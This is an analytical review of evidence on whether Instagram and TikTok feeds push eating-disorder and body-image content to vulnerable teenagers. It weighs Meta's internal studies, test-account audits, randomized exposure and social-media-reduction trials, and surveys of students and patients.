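Meta can look up what its users saw, so it doesn't need them to donate their data. During the 2023–24 school year, its researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers about how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then manually sampled posts those teenagers had seen over three months. Meta did not publish the results, but Reuters obtained an internal summary. Deccan Chronicle ran the Reuters story as *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*.

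The researchers counted what Meta calls eating-disorder-adjacent content, meaning posts that prominently display the chest, buttocks or thighs, explicitly judge body types, or relate to disordered eating or negative body image. Instagram permits such posts. They made up 10.5% of the posts seen by 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, and 3.3% of those seen by the others.

This category is much wider than pro-eating-disorder content on TikTok and could include a holiday photo in a bikini. So the 10.5% can't be compared with the 1.2% in the TikTok records, and it doesn't show that Instagram is worse. The groups also differ. Nobody checked whether these teenagers had an eating disorder, and most probably did not, since they made up 19% of the sample.

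They also saw more posts that Meta classes as mature themes, risky behaviour, harm and cruelty, or suffering. These made up 27% of what they saw, compared with 13.6% for the other teenagers, so the result may not be about body image alone. Instagram may detect that a teenager is unhappy and show them distressing posts of every kind. Other possible explanations are that unhappy teenagers seek out or linger on darker material in general, or that the two groups differed in age or in the accounts they followed.

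Meta's researchers wrote, "It is not possible to establish the causal direction of these findings," and raised the possibility that teenagers who already felt bad were looking for such posts. They also grouped teenagers by whether they felt bad after using Instagram, not by whether they disliked their bodies beforehand. If body-focused posts do make people feel bad, seeing many of them could have put some teenagers among the 223. The study therefore can't show that Instagram sent more of these posts to people who were already vulnerable, although that is how the headline reads.

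Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, was less cautious. She called the methods robust and thought the results supported the idea that Instagram profiles psychologically vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content, because most of what people see on social media comes from the feed, not from searches. This weakens the simplest version of the selection argument, that unhappy teenagers search for such content. It doesn't address the possibility that they shape their feeds by following fitness models or stopping to look at pictures of them.

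Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the research showed the company was committed to understanding young people's experiences and improving its products. He added that Instagram had since halved the amount of age-restricted content it shows to teenagers.

Meta's screening tools could not detect 98.5% of the sensitive content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. This did not surprise the researchers, because the tools are designed to detect posts that break the rules, and these posts did not. Meta had only recently begun to build software that could recognise them. Until that software existed, Instagram's ranking system could learn from a girl's pauses on such posts, but the company had no automatic way to notice that she was being shown a great many of them.

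### What accounts run by researchers receive

Two test accounts can be identical except for which videos they pause on. If only one account's feed fills up with dieting videos, the pauses are the likely reason. Differences between real users' feeds are harder to explain because the users differ in many other ways that might be responsible, including how they felt to begin with.

Utrecht University's *TikTok's recommendation algorithm is harmful to people prone to eating disorders* describes one of the simpler audits. Researchers at the university's Data School, working with two Dutch news organisations, ran 12 automated accounts that initially simulated an interest in dieting, fitness or slim women. Within half an hour, the accounts were receiving a constant stream of videos relating to eating disorders. Automation made the test more consistent than it would have been with people, because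 software follows the same script every time. But videos "relating to" eating disorders include warnings and recovery stories as well as harmful material, so the result mainly shows how fast TikTok narrows a feed.

The best-known audits come from a campaign group. For *Deadly by Design* (2022), its researchers opened eight TikTok accounts as 13-year-olds, two in each of four countries. For half an hour, they paused on and liked any video about body image or mental health. One account received eating disorder content within eight minutes. On average, the feeds showed a video about body image or mental health every 39 seconds. In each country, one account's username mentioned losing weight, and these accounts received about three times as many harmful videos as the others.

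TikTok objected that the test activity did not reflect how real people use the app. A child who liked every video about bodies would be unusual, but the test does show what TikTok would have shown her. The group also counted videos without separating those meant to help from those meant to harm, so "harmful" is too broad a label for them.

The comparison between usernames is more interesting but less reliable. A real difference would mean that TikTok responded to a sign of vulnerability that the user had typed in herself. But when a feed's earlier results shape its later ones, as in the worked example of compounding pauses, a chance difference in the first few videos can grow into a large one within half an hour. Two accounts with the same script could therefore drift apart by chance, and four pairs of accounts are too few to tell that from a real effect.

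The same group repeated the exercise in late 2026 with accounts posing as boys. Center for Countering Digital Harm's *Protect Kids from Online Harm* gives the main results of its report, *The Looks Trap*, which concerns "looksmaxxing", the pursuit of male attractiveness by means ranging from skincare to drugs and surgery. According to a news article for Paktechstan (Faisal, 2026), the group ran six accounts in Britain, Ireland and the US, each posing as a 13-year-old boy. Over two hours of scrolling, the accounts paused on and liked videos about looks, fitness and building muscle, and they received 6,781 posts.

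One account received harmful looksmaxxing content within eight minutes, and another received suicide or self-harm content within five. By the second hour, according to the group, one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's rules. After the researchers simulated worsening body anxiety, the accounts received 19 times as many recommendations about suicide and self-harm.

The one-in-four figure is the most informative of these, if the group judged the rules correctly, because it uses TikTok's standard instead of the campaigners' own. The times are less informative. Only one account out of six got there in eight minutes, and headline writers tend to choose the fastest time. If each account ran for the full two hours, it went through a post about every six seconds, although the average TikTok video lasts about 30 seconds. Stopping only for jawlines and muscles gives TikTok an unusually clear signal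 of interest. A real boy who watches football, jokes and muscle videos in the same evening would give a less clear signal, and his feed would presumably change more slowly. The 19-fold rise also means little without the starting number, which may have been close to zero.

In July 2025, Media Matters, an American media watchdog, ran an even simpler test. Its staff opened one TikTok account and searched for phrases about weight loss. Within a few days the account's feed had filled with pro-eating-disorder content, although TikTok had already banned the #SkinnyTok hashtag. With one account and no comparison, the test is closer to an anecdote than an experiment. It shows that ordinary searches about weight loss can be enough to bring up this content, but it can't show what TikTok would recommend to someone who hadn't searched for anything.

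In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate audited YouTube using the profile of a 13-year-old girl who had just watched an eating disorder video. About one in three recommended videos contained harmful eating disorder content. The group's later report, *What I Wish I’d Never Seen*, puts the proportion at one in nine for videos recommended to young girls. YouTube may have improved, or the group may have tested it differently.

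Platforms say they give younger users more protection, and test accounts are well suited to checking this. Xue and colleagues ran TikTok accounts with different stated ages, using some only to watch videos and others to engage actively, and classified more than 7,000 videos as harmful or not. In their preliminary results, the harmful content that youth and adult accounts received differed very little. The study covered harmful content in general, so the result may not hold for content about dieting and body image.

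The accounts in the campaign group's TikTok audits both paused on videos and liked them, so the audits can't separate the effects of the two. The donated records suggest that likes explain little of what patients receive and that passive signals, such as pausing, may explain a lot. A better test would run many accounts that pause on the same kinds of video without liking them, alongside others that pause just as long on cooking or football. Griffiths and colleagues propose another test, in which accounts engage only with recovery videos and researchers check whether pro-eating-disorder videos follow.

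### How quickly an audit goes out of date

Even a careful audit's findings may soon be out of date. Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to reproduce earlier studies that used test accounts. They could run the studies only after adapting the procedures, because the app and the videos on it had changed and the original researchers had not fully described their methods. They found that the earlier results often held only for a short time.

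Their work applies to every audit in this area, though it was not specifically about eating disorders. Companies adjust ranking weights and block hashtags, creators invent new ones, and fashions in body ideals change. The Utrecht result, for example, covers 12 TikTok accounts over half an hour, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a description of the app in December 2026. Similar results from different teams, years apart, give some reason to think the general tendency has lasted, though the exact figures almost certainly have not. I would put less weight on this agreement if groups tend not to publicise audits that find nothing, which seems likely for campaigners and newsrooms.

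Regulators can demand information that outsiders can't get. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the EU's Digital Services Act over the "rabbit hole effect" of its For You feed (The Brussels Times, *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks*, 2026). The Commission said that watching or liking one type of video brings more of the same, including videos about mental health struggles and body image. It alleges that TikTok did not adequately assess this risk, which could be a breach even if no one has measured how many vulnerable users the feed affects.

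### From delivery to harm

These studies address the first two of the five links in the claim of harm. The second link is that vulnerable users receive more of the harmful material. The evidence for it is good only for young women with anorexia on TikTok. It is weaker for teenagers on Instagram who are unhappy with their bodies, because of how Meta formed its groups. The evidence for boys comes from a few scripted accounts.

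The first link, that the aim of the system changes what people see, is harder to establish than the audits suggest. They show that feeds respond to behaviour, but so would a search engine or a feed built to show people what they find most useful. To show that ranking by engagement is responsible, researchers would need to give similar users differently ranked feeds and compare what they see, and none of these studies does that.

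Records of which videos a feed delivers cannot show how those videos affect the person watching. The 44-fold difference would be the same whether every one of those videos made patients worse or none had any effect. Following people over time would help. *A Study of Tiktok Use*, a notice from Australia's National Eating Disorders Collaboration, describes a six-month study by the Melbourne team of how exposure to appearance-focused videos relates to body dissatisfaction and eating disorder symptoms. That study could establish whether exposure or symptoms increase first.

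Meta could check the histories it already has for the 223 teenagers to see whether body-focused posts became more common before or after they began to feel bad. It could also show fewer such posts to a random half of a new group and ask everyone in the group the same question a few months later.

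## Experiments on seeing appearance content and on using social media less

Random assignment can rule out selection, which records of what feeds deliver can't do. If chance decides who watches which videos or who stays off Instagram, the groups should start out alike on average, so a difference that appears afterwards probably comes from the assignment. Some researchers show people appearance-focused posts and ask how they feel minutes later. Others get people to use social media less for days or weeks.

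### Eight minutes of pro-anorexia videos

In *#ForYou?*, Blackburn and Hogg (2024) randomly assigned 273 women aged 18 to 28, nearly all living in Australia, to watch one of two seven-to-eight-minute compilations of TikTok videos. One had about six minutes of videos that joked about, displayed or gave advice on disordered eating, plus a minute of workout and diet videos promising a slimmer body. The other showed nature, cooking, animals and comedy.

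The women answered two questionnaires before and after watching. In the first, they rated how satisfied they were with their looks at that moment on a nine-point scale. The second measured how far they had internalised thin and athletic ideals and how much pressure they felt to meet them, with totals from 22 to 110.

| Measure | Videos | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body satisfaction | Pro-anorexia | 4.10 | 3.66 | −0.44 |
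| Body satisfaction | Neutral | 4.39 | 4.22 | −0.17 |
| Ideals and pressure | Pro-anorexia | 68.9 | 70.8 | +1.9 |
| Ideals and pressure | Neutral | 67.2 | 66.8 | −0.4 |

The effect of the pro-anorexia videos is the difference between the two groups' changes, which was 0.27 points for body satisfaction and 2.3 points for ideals and pressure. Both differences were statistically significant and equal to about 0.16 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly how far scores typically lie from the average). A drop of that size in body satisfaction would move a woman from the middle of the group to about the 44th percentile.

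Satisfaction also fell among women who watched the neutral videos. Blackburn and Hogg suggest that people may become more critical of their bodies just by answering the same questions about them twice. They also note that the neutral compilation included two minutes of footage showing arms, legs and hands. Without the neutral-video group, they would have overestimated the effect by more than half.

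Of the 838 people who agreed to take part, 555 did not finish. Most of them left during questions about their looks or eating, before the video, so the video can't have driven them away. But the women who found those questions hardest may be missing from the results. Of the women who finished, 126 had watched the pro-anorexia videos and 147 had not. Some women may have left because of those videos, though chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

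The researchers also excluded nine people for their age and one who disclosed a past eating disorder diagnosis. The remaining women still had some symptoms, averaging about 16 on a questionnaire about eating attitudes, where a score of 20 usually prompts a referral for assessment.

The compilation was far more concentrated than most real feeds. If its clips were of average length for TikTok, the six minutes contained about 12 of them. The median patient in the Melbourne team's 2026 records received 13.5 pro-eating-disorder videos in a month. The women in the experiment therefore saw roughly a month's worth in one sitting, and the researchers did not measure how they felt the next day.

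### Milder videos, and what to compare them with

Most of the appearance-related videos people see are milder than this. Pryde and Prichard showed young Australian women "fitspiration", fitness videos meant to inspire exercise. According to Blackburn and Hogg, the videos worsened the women's mood and led them to compare their appearance more, but did not increase body dissatisfaction. Pryde and Prichard had left out the harmful themes that often appear in such videos. Blackburn and Hogg also suggest that watching bodies do something difficult may draw attention away from how those bodies look.

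Griffiths and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that fitness videos affect body image through comparison. That fits Festinger's theory, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the videos affect mood. The experiment randomized which videos the women watched but not how much they compared themselves with the people in them, and women who already felt worse may have compared themselves more.

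Another experiment found no overall effect. Kinkel-Ram and colleagues showed 434 American women about ten minutes of Instagram images of either low-calorie food or travel, and the two groups did not differ afterwards, according to the systematic review *Effectiveness of interventions to help mitigate the influence of social networks*. Pictures of food may affect viewers less than pictures of bodies do.

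*Combating weight-stigmatization in online spaces* (Kilby and Mickelson, 2025) compared four kinds of TikTok video: body-positive, body-neutral, weight-stigmatising and travel. The participants were 326 American women and gender-diverse people aged 18 to 67, who each watched about 20 clips over five minutes. Body-positive videos encourage people to love how they look, while body-neutral ones play down looks and emphasise what a body can do. The weight-stigmatising videos featured thin creators talking about dieting, slimming clothes and exercise for weight loss, but did not explicitly promote disordered eating. The travel videos did not show their creators' bodies.

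| Videos | Body dissatisfaction before (0–100) | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body-positive | 53.8 | 45.7 | −8.0 |
| Body-neutral | 58.7 | 51.3 | −7.4 |
| Travel | 54.0 | 49.5 | −4.5 |
| Weight-stigmatising | 58.1 | 61.1 | +3.0 |

After adjusting for initial dissatisfaction, people who watched the stigmatising videos were about 7 points more dissatisfied than those who watched the travel videos, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Most of that gap arose because dissatisfaction fell in the travel group. The 3-point rise among people who watched the stigmatising videos was not statistically significant, although their mood clearly worsened.

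The body-positive and body-neutral videos did not do significantly better than the travel videos. People who watched travel videos also thought about their own looks much less (0.7 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.3 to 2.4 in the other groups). For someone who can't stop comparing their body with others', watching videos that aren't about bodies may help about as much as watching body-positive or body-neutral ones.

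Participants were least keen to see more of the stigmatising videos, rating their interest at 0.9 out of 4, compared with 1.5 to 1.9 for the other kinds. An engagement-driven feed would show people fewer of these videos if they acted on such preferences. The experiment didn't test whether they would swipe past the videos or linger on them, because everyone had to watch for five minutes.

### Fifteen posts a day for five days

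Few experiments repeat the exposure or check on people later. *#Fitmom*, a Canadian trial by Tang and colleagues (2022), did both with 132 women who had given birth in the previous six months. One group spent five days viewing 15 social media posts a day about bodies and low-calorie food, while the other viewed advice on feeding children.

Afterwards, the first group scored 2.26 points worse on a questionnaire about eating attitudes, and a month later the gap was still 2.03 points. It also reported more restrained eating (deliberately limiting food to control weight), by 0.39 points on a five-point scale just after the posts and 0.29 a month later. The groups did not differ in physical activity.

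This is the best experimental evidence here that the effects can outlast the session, and it covers reported eating as well as feelings. But it comes from one small trial, in women whose bodies have just changed and who may feel particular pressure to lose weight. The same five days might affect a 16-year-old boy, or a woman with a long history of anorexia, differently.

### An hour a day for three weeks

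Other trials instead ask people to use social media less. For *Reducing Social Media Use Improves Appearance and Weight Esteem in Youth*, Thai, Davis and colleagues (2023) recruited Canadian students aged 17 to 25 who used social media on their phones for at least two hours a day and had symptoms of depression or anxiety. After a week of normal use, they asked a randomly chosen half to limit their use to one hour a day for three weeks. The students sent in daily screenshots of their phones' usage records, a better measure than asking them to remember.

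The final analysis covered 220 students, about three-quarters of them women. Those with the one-hour limit more than halved their use, from 168 minutes a day to 78, though many went over the limit. The other students' use rose from 181 minutes a day to 189.

Students' feelings about their appearance improved from 2.95 to 3.15 on a five-point scale in the reduced-use group and from 2.72 to 2.76 in the other group. Satisfaction with weight rose from 3.16 to 3.32 in the reduced-use group and from 3.01 to 3.02 in the other. The reduced-use group therefore improved by about 0.16 points more on appearance and 0.15 more on weight.

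The appearance score is an average of five questions, so 0.16 points equals a total of 0.8 points across them. That is equivalent to four in five students moving up one step on one question and keeping their other answers the same.

Thai and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.28 and 0.27, which they call small to medium. These figures measure the improvement against how much the students' changes varied. The effects are about 0.18 and 0.14 standard deviations when measured against the spread between students, as with the pro-anorexia videos above.

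The result partly repeats the team's smaller pilot study, in which limiting use improved how students felt about their appearance but not how they felt about their weight. Men and women did not differ significantly in how much they benefited, but with only 50 men in the sample, the trial could easily have missed a difference. We also do not know whether the improvement lasted, or whether students could have kept to the limit without daily reminders. All of them had volunteered for a study about limiting screen time, so they may have been more willing than most to cut down.

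### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

The largest trial measured mood, not body image. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues worked with Meta in the weeks before the 2020 US election. They recruited 19,857 adult Facebook users and 15,585 adult Instagram users. They paid a random 27% to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest to deactivate for only the first week.

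At the end, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks. Staying off Facebook improved a score combining these answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041. On average, this is equivalent to about four people in a hundred saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". By comparison, the psychological treatments in a meta-analysis the researchers cite improved well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the many other outcomes in the study.

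The benefit of leaving Instagram was largest for women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations. In every other group it was less than half as large and could have been zero. This matches the common worry about Instagram, but the researchers had not planned the comparison, and unplanned comparisons are more likely to turn up differences by chance. People who had felt worse at the start did not benefit significantly more than others from leaving either platform, so the results don't support the idea that the effect is concentrated among people who are already distressed.

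Phone records from some participants show that people who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps, while those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. The Instagram part of the trial therefore compared Instagram with a mixture of TikTok, YouTube, web browsing and other phone use. If some of those apps showed people bodies similar to those on Instagram, the trial would have understated the effect of seeing fewer such bodies.

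Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment. Meta also invited no one under 18, although eating disorders most often begin at around 15.

### Meta's earlier test and the problem of expectations

In 2020, Meta ran a smaller test of its own, called Project Mercury, in which its researchers and the survey firm Nielsen had people stop using Facebook for a week. These people reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to court filings covered in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). US school districts suing Meta and other platforms allege that the company then ended the project instead of publishing the result.

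The finding on social comparison is the most relevant to body image, although people can also compare careers, holidays and friendships. News coverage of the filings gives no effect sizes, so the improvement could have been large or trivial. An early version of the story in The Jakarta Post (2025) described the project as also covering Instagram, but the result quoted there is likewise for people who stopped using Facebook.

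Meta's defence is that the study could not separate the effect of leaving Facebook from what people expected to feel. Fast Company reports that spokesperson Andy Stone said the company was disappointed by the failure to overcome these "expectation effects". Someone who has read that Facebook makes people miserable may report feeling better after a week away even if nothing has changed. But Firstpost quotes one Meta employee as writing, "The Nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison."

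The objection is reasonable, and it applies to many studies besides Meta's. A drug trial can use a placebo to hide which patients are getting the drug, but people who take a break from Facebook know they are taking one. Thai and colleagues did not tell students that the study was about mental health, but those who received a daily email telling them to cut down could probably guess. Exposure experiments have the same weakness. A woman who answers the same questions about her body before and after watching videos about starvation will have some idea of what the researchers expect.

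Allcott and colleagues dealt with participants' expectations better than most. Both of their groups deactivated for at least a week, so everyone knew they were in a study about leaving social media. This should have reduced the difference in expectations between the groups, though people who stayed away for six weeks might still have expected a larger benefit. They found smaller effects than Thai and colleagues, which would be consistent with expectations having inflated the earlier result. But they also studied a broader group of adults and asked about mood, so the comparison is only weak evidence of that.

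Expectations could also explain why young women seemed to benefit most from leaving Instagram, if they had heard the most about its harms. But the best-known press reports about Instagram and teenage girls, based on leaked Meta documents, appeared in September 2021, ten months after the experiment ended, which makes this explanation less likely.

### Why people with eating disorders are missing

None of the main trials described here tested people diagnosed with an eating disorder. Exposure experiments have a good ethical reason for this, since researchers should not show someone with anorexia a video they suspect will make it worse. One exception is a master's thesis by Green, cited by Blackburn and Hogg, in which people with diagnosed eating disorders reported worse symptoms after ten minutes of pro-anorexia content on Tumblr. That is weak evidence for an important claim, and few ethics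 committees would probably approve a repeat of the experiment.

The results from healthier people could understate or overstate the effect on vulnerable people. Blackburn and Hogg cite an older meta-analysis by Groesz and colleagues in which images of thin models had a larger effect on people who were more susceptible to the thin ideal. If the same holds for TikTok, the average effect in a general sample is too low for vulnerable users. But someone who sees such videos every day may barely react to another eight minutes of them. She may already have suffered most of the harm, which a short experiment would not detect.

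Trials that reduce exposure mostly avoid the ethical problem because they remove a suspected cause of harm. Researchers could run one with patients in treatment, provided they monitored for the loss of friends and recovery support. Thai and colleagues came closest, but they selected students for symptoms of depression or anxiety, not for disordered eating or poor body image.

### How far the two designs agree

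The table puts the main results on a common scale by expressing them relative to the spread between people's scores. The figures for the first three trials are rough conversions from published averages.

| Trial | Comparison | Outcome | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn and Hogg | Pro-anorexia or neutral videos for 7–8 minutes | Body satisfaction | 0.16 worse |
| Kilby and Mickelson | Weight-stigmatising or travel videos for 5 minutes | Body dissatisfaction | 0.25 worse |
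| Thai and colleagues | Half the usual use or normal use for 3 weeks | Appearance esteem | 0.18 better |
| Thai and colleagues | Half the usual use or normal use for 3 weeks | Weight esteem | 0.14 better |
| Allcott and colleagues | Off Facebook for 6 weeks or 1 week | Mood | 0.06 better |
| Allcott and colleagues | Off Instagram for 6 weeks or 1 week | Mood | 0.04 better |

The two kinds of experiment have consistent results. People tend to feel somewhat worse after seeing harmful appearance content and somewhat better after using social media less. But the similar figures for Blackburn and Hogg and for Thai and colleagues are mostly a coincidence, because the first study measured a dip that might fade within hours and the second measured a change in how people felt after three weeks.

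Exposure experiments and reduction trials also test different causes. In an exposure experiment, researchers choose the videos that people watch, so they test the effect of the content. Griffiths and colleagues describe the content in such experiments as algorithmically recommended, but Blackburn and Hogg's participants all watched the same fixed compilation, not videos selected by their own feeds. In a reduction trial, people use the whole service less, so their exposure to posts, ranking, notifications and messages from friends changes at once, as does the time they have left for sleep. Students in the trial by Thai and colleagues might have felt better because they saw fewer bodies or because they went to bed earlier.

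Neither type of experiment isolates the effect of ranking posts by engagement. Both would produce much the same results if TikTok and Instagram showed posts in random order, as long as those posts included enough idealised bodies.

### Randomising the ranking itself

A more direct experiment would keep people on the app and randomly assign them either the normal feed or one that ignores how long they linger on body-focused posts. Researchers would record what each group saw and measure body image and eating symptoms for several months. Because the altered feed is meant to reduce exposure to these posts, the experiment could include people with marked body dissatisfaction, and perhaps patients, more safely than a trial that exposes people to them deliberately.

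Meta has already allowed something similar for research on politics. In the 2020 collaboration that produced the deactivation trial, researchers also changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, an announcement from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), reports that the algorithm strongly influenced what people saw, but that changing it for a few months was unlikely to change their political attitudes. Body image might respond differently, but this result is a reason not to assume that changing people's feeds will change how they feel.

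Companies can also test single features. According to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, Meta tried hiding like counts on posts and found that likes mattered less to teenagers and their well-being improved, but measures of engagement and revenue fell.

A ranking trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, researchers would need about 1,600 people per group, or fewer if they adjusted for how participants felt at the start. For an effect of 0.05, they would need more than 6,000 per group. All participants would have to be vulnerable users, since an average across all users could hide an effect on this group. A university would struggle to recruit that many, and only the platform can change its ranking system directly.

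If the new ranking reduced body-focused posts and people's body image improved, that would be strong evidence that the old ranking was harmful. If people saw fewer of these posts but their body image stayed the same, the posts might matter less than the short experiments suggest, or the harm might take longer to undo. If people still saw as many of these posts, the accounts they follow and the searches they make would be a more likely source than the ranking.

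## What surveys, interviews and follow-up studies find

Until a platform runs that trial, researchers mostly have to ask people about the effects of months of ordinary use. Surveys and interviews reach people with eating disorders, whom the main experiments left out. But people may misjudge what made them unhappy, and those who volunteer for a survey about social media and eating disorders may already have decided whether social media is harmful.

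### The figure of one in three teenage girls

The best-known survey result on this subject comes from documents that an employee leaked in 2021 from Facebook, which owns Instagram and is now called Meta. In *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show*, Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2021) quoted an internal slide about Instagram from 2019: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

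Facebook later released the slides as *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, with notes on how its staff had run the survey. According to the notes, staff asked each user whether they had had any of six difficult experiences, chosen at random from a longer list, in the past 30 days. The experiences could have happened anywhere, not just on Instagram. Anyone who said yes to at least one then answered follow-up questions about one of them, including whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or made no difference.

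The figure covers only girls who had already reported a problem with body image. If half of all teenage girls had such a problem, one in three of those girls would be one in six of all girls. Fewer than 150 girls in six countries answered the question. They were not a random sample, and even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points either way.

Facebook's public reply, *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021), made the same point about the denominator and gave more of the results. For 11 of the 12 problems on the slide, including "eating issues" but not body image, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram made it better than said it made it worse.

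| Problem the girls reported | Instagram made it better | No difference | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |

The contrast between body image and the other problems is more informative than the one-in-three figure. All the girls answered the same question about the same app, so a general habit of blaming or defending Instagram would not explain why they judged it so much more harshly on body image. The 10.5-point gap between "worse" and "better" on body image alone is weaker evidence, because it could be due to chance in a group this small.

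Raychoudhury was right about the denominator, but her broader defence relies on a survey whose method, according to Facebook's own notes, is not fit for testing claims about cause and effect. If so, the survey can't show that Instagram relieves loneliness or that it harms body image. The result for eating issues is especially hard to interpret, because a girl who wants to eat less may feel helped by posts that a doctor would call dangerous.

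Other leaked surveys were much larger. Fairplay's *Research on Instagram and teens*, a campaign group's summary of the documents, describes one from February 2021 with 50,590 people in ten countries. Among teenage girls, 37% said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies or looks. Among everyone surveyed, 26% said this, and 23% said they often or always saw posts that made them feel better. These percentages include people with no existing body image problem, so Meta's objection about the denominator does not apply to them. But seeing posts that make you feel worse is different from developing a lasting problem, and 44% of the girls disliked their weight apart from Instagram.

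In 2020, Facebook's researchers surveyed 100,000 people in nine countries and combined the answers with records of what they had seen. Euronews (2021) reported that teenagers were more prone than adults to comparisons that made them feel bad. People who saw more celebrities' posts tended to feel worse, but people who saw more celebrities' Stories, which are less polished and disappear after a day, tended to feel better. If the link with posts existed only because insecure people follow more celebrities, people who saw more Stories should also have felt worse. The difference suggests that something about the posts themselves may matter, but it is only a correlation.

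The documents also contradict the Harvard discussion paper's claim that Project Daisy, which hid like counts, improved teenagers' well-being. Fairplay's summary reports that negative comparison fell by about 2%, but Wells and colleagues quote a slide on which Facebook employees said they had seen no change in overall well-being.

### Surveys of students and patients

Academic surveys more often ask about particular kinds of content. *Association between engagement with appearance and eating related TikTok content* (Dondzilo, Rodgers and Dietel, 2024) surveyed 230 undergraduates, 78% of them women. Students who engaged more with videos about looks and eating also received a higher proportion of such videos, compared themselves more with better-looking people, and had more eating disorder symptoms. Neither screen time nor a general tendency to engage with videos was associated with symptoms.

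Griffiths and colleagues analysed these results as a chain from engagement to recommendations to comparison to symptoms. But they measured everything at one time, so the same data might also fit a chain that starts with symptoms. When they write that engagement "predicted" more recommendations, they mean a statistical association. They did not track changes in the students' feeds, so the study is weaker evidence of a feedback loop than it sounds. It also left out watch time, as PsyPost's *Can TikTok exacerbate eating disorders* points out, and watch time may be the signal that matters most.

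At an eating disorder centre in Bologna, 59% of young patients said that TikTok made them feel more insecure. For *The use of TikTok among children and adolescents with Eating Disorders*, Pruccoli, De Rosa and colleagues (2022) offered an anonymous questionnaire to every patient who attended during three weeks in early 2021, and 78 of the 91 took part. Such a high response rate is rare in this field, and it means the result depends little on who chose to answer. The patients were 14.5 years old on average, and all but five were girls. The abstract describes the finding as reduced self-esteem, but it comes from a yes-or-no question, not a self-esteem questionnaire.

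Of the patients, 55% said TikTok had shown them pro-anorexia videos they hadn't looked for, and 64% said the same of recovery videos. Patients who felt more insecure searched more often for both diet and recovery videos, but not for pro-anorexia ones. The patients most often praised TikTok for an algorithm that found videos and people matching their interests, and most often complained that it kept showing the same trends until the trends changed how people thought and behaved.

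*Social Media, Eating Disorders, and Self-Harm Risk* (2026), from the American charity the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), reports a higher figure from a weaker sample. For 13 days in April, NEDA ran an online survey open to anyone who had experienced an eating disorder, cared for someone with one or treated eating disorders professionally. It received 2,670 responses, of which only 1,164 were complete. People whom social media had hurt had more reason to take part, so the survey can't show how common such harm is.

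NEDA also words its headline figure in two ways. In one place, it reports that 82% of individuals had restricted, binged or purged after seeing body-focused content. In another, it reports that 82% of respondents say social media has triggered eating disorder thoughts or behaviours. The second claim is much milder because it includes people who had only the thoughts.

Comparisons between NEDA's respondents are more useful. People who said that social media had triggered eating disorder thoughts or behaviours spent about as much time online as those who said it hadn't. But they were twice as likely to find body-focused content hard to avoid, and over four times as likely to belong to private groups for dieting or thinspiration. NEDA concludes that changing what platforms show people would do the most good, and that time limits alone don't address what people see. The similarity in time online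 fits the results of Dondzilo and colleagues and the donated TikTok records. But an illness could lead someone to join a thinspiration group, and students in the trial by Thai and colleagues did feel better about their looks after cutting their hours online.

Surveys can make helpful content look harmful. *TikTok and Instagram as Putative Social Media in Promoting Healthy Eating Habits* (Orsolini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) reports that TikTok use and seeing body-positive or body-neutral content both predicted a higher risk of eating disorders among young Italians. But in Kilby and Mickelson's experiment, people randomly assigned to watch such videos felt better about their bodies afterwards. The most likely explanation is that people who are struggling look for body-positive videos. They may look for diet videos too, which would explain some of the link between diet videos and symptoms.

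Statistical adjustment doesn't solve this problem. *Association between social media use, social appearance anxiety, and eating disorder risk*, a survey of adolescents published in October 2026, found a weak correlation of 0.22 between social media use and eating disorder risk. No direct link remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as anxiety about looks and body image. If anxious teenagers just use social media more, the adjustment correctly removed a false link, but if social media raises the risk by making teenagers anxious about their looks, the adjustment removed the effect the researchers were looking for.

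### What people say in interviews

Interviews help explain why some people keep watching videos they know are bad for them. Parnell and colleagues interviewed 30 young people in Britain and analysed what 17 of them said about TikTok's effects on their mental health. All 17 were women aged 18 to 25, and ten disclosed a diagnosis of anorexia. None of the men interviewed talked about TikTok.

Several of the women understood how the feed worked but still felt unable to control what it showed them. One knew that engaging with weight-loss videos would bring her more of them, but found them too compelling to scroll past. Another used the "not interested" button but was always tempted to look at the account behind the video, and the researchers suspect that these visits cancelled out the button's effect. A third implied that she could mute and block things only when she was in a healthy state of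 mind. If that is common, these controls are least useful to people during the worst periods of their illness.

The model by Kleinberg and colleagues describes a conflict between impulsive and considered selves. The women's accounts resemble this conflict, except that the considered self was also divided. One woman said recovery videos made her feel she wasn't working hard enough at getting better, while another part of her wanted to stay ill. Others sought out images they knew would upset them.

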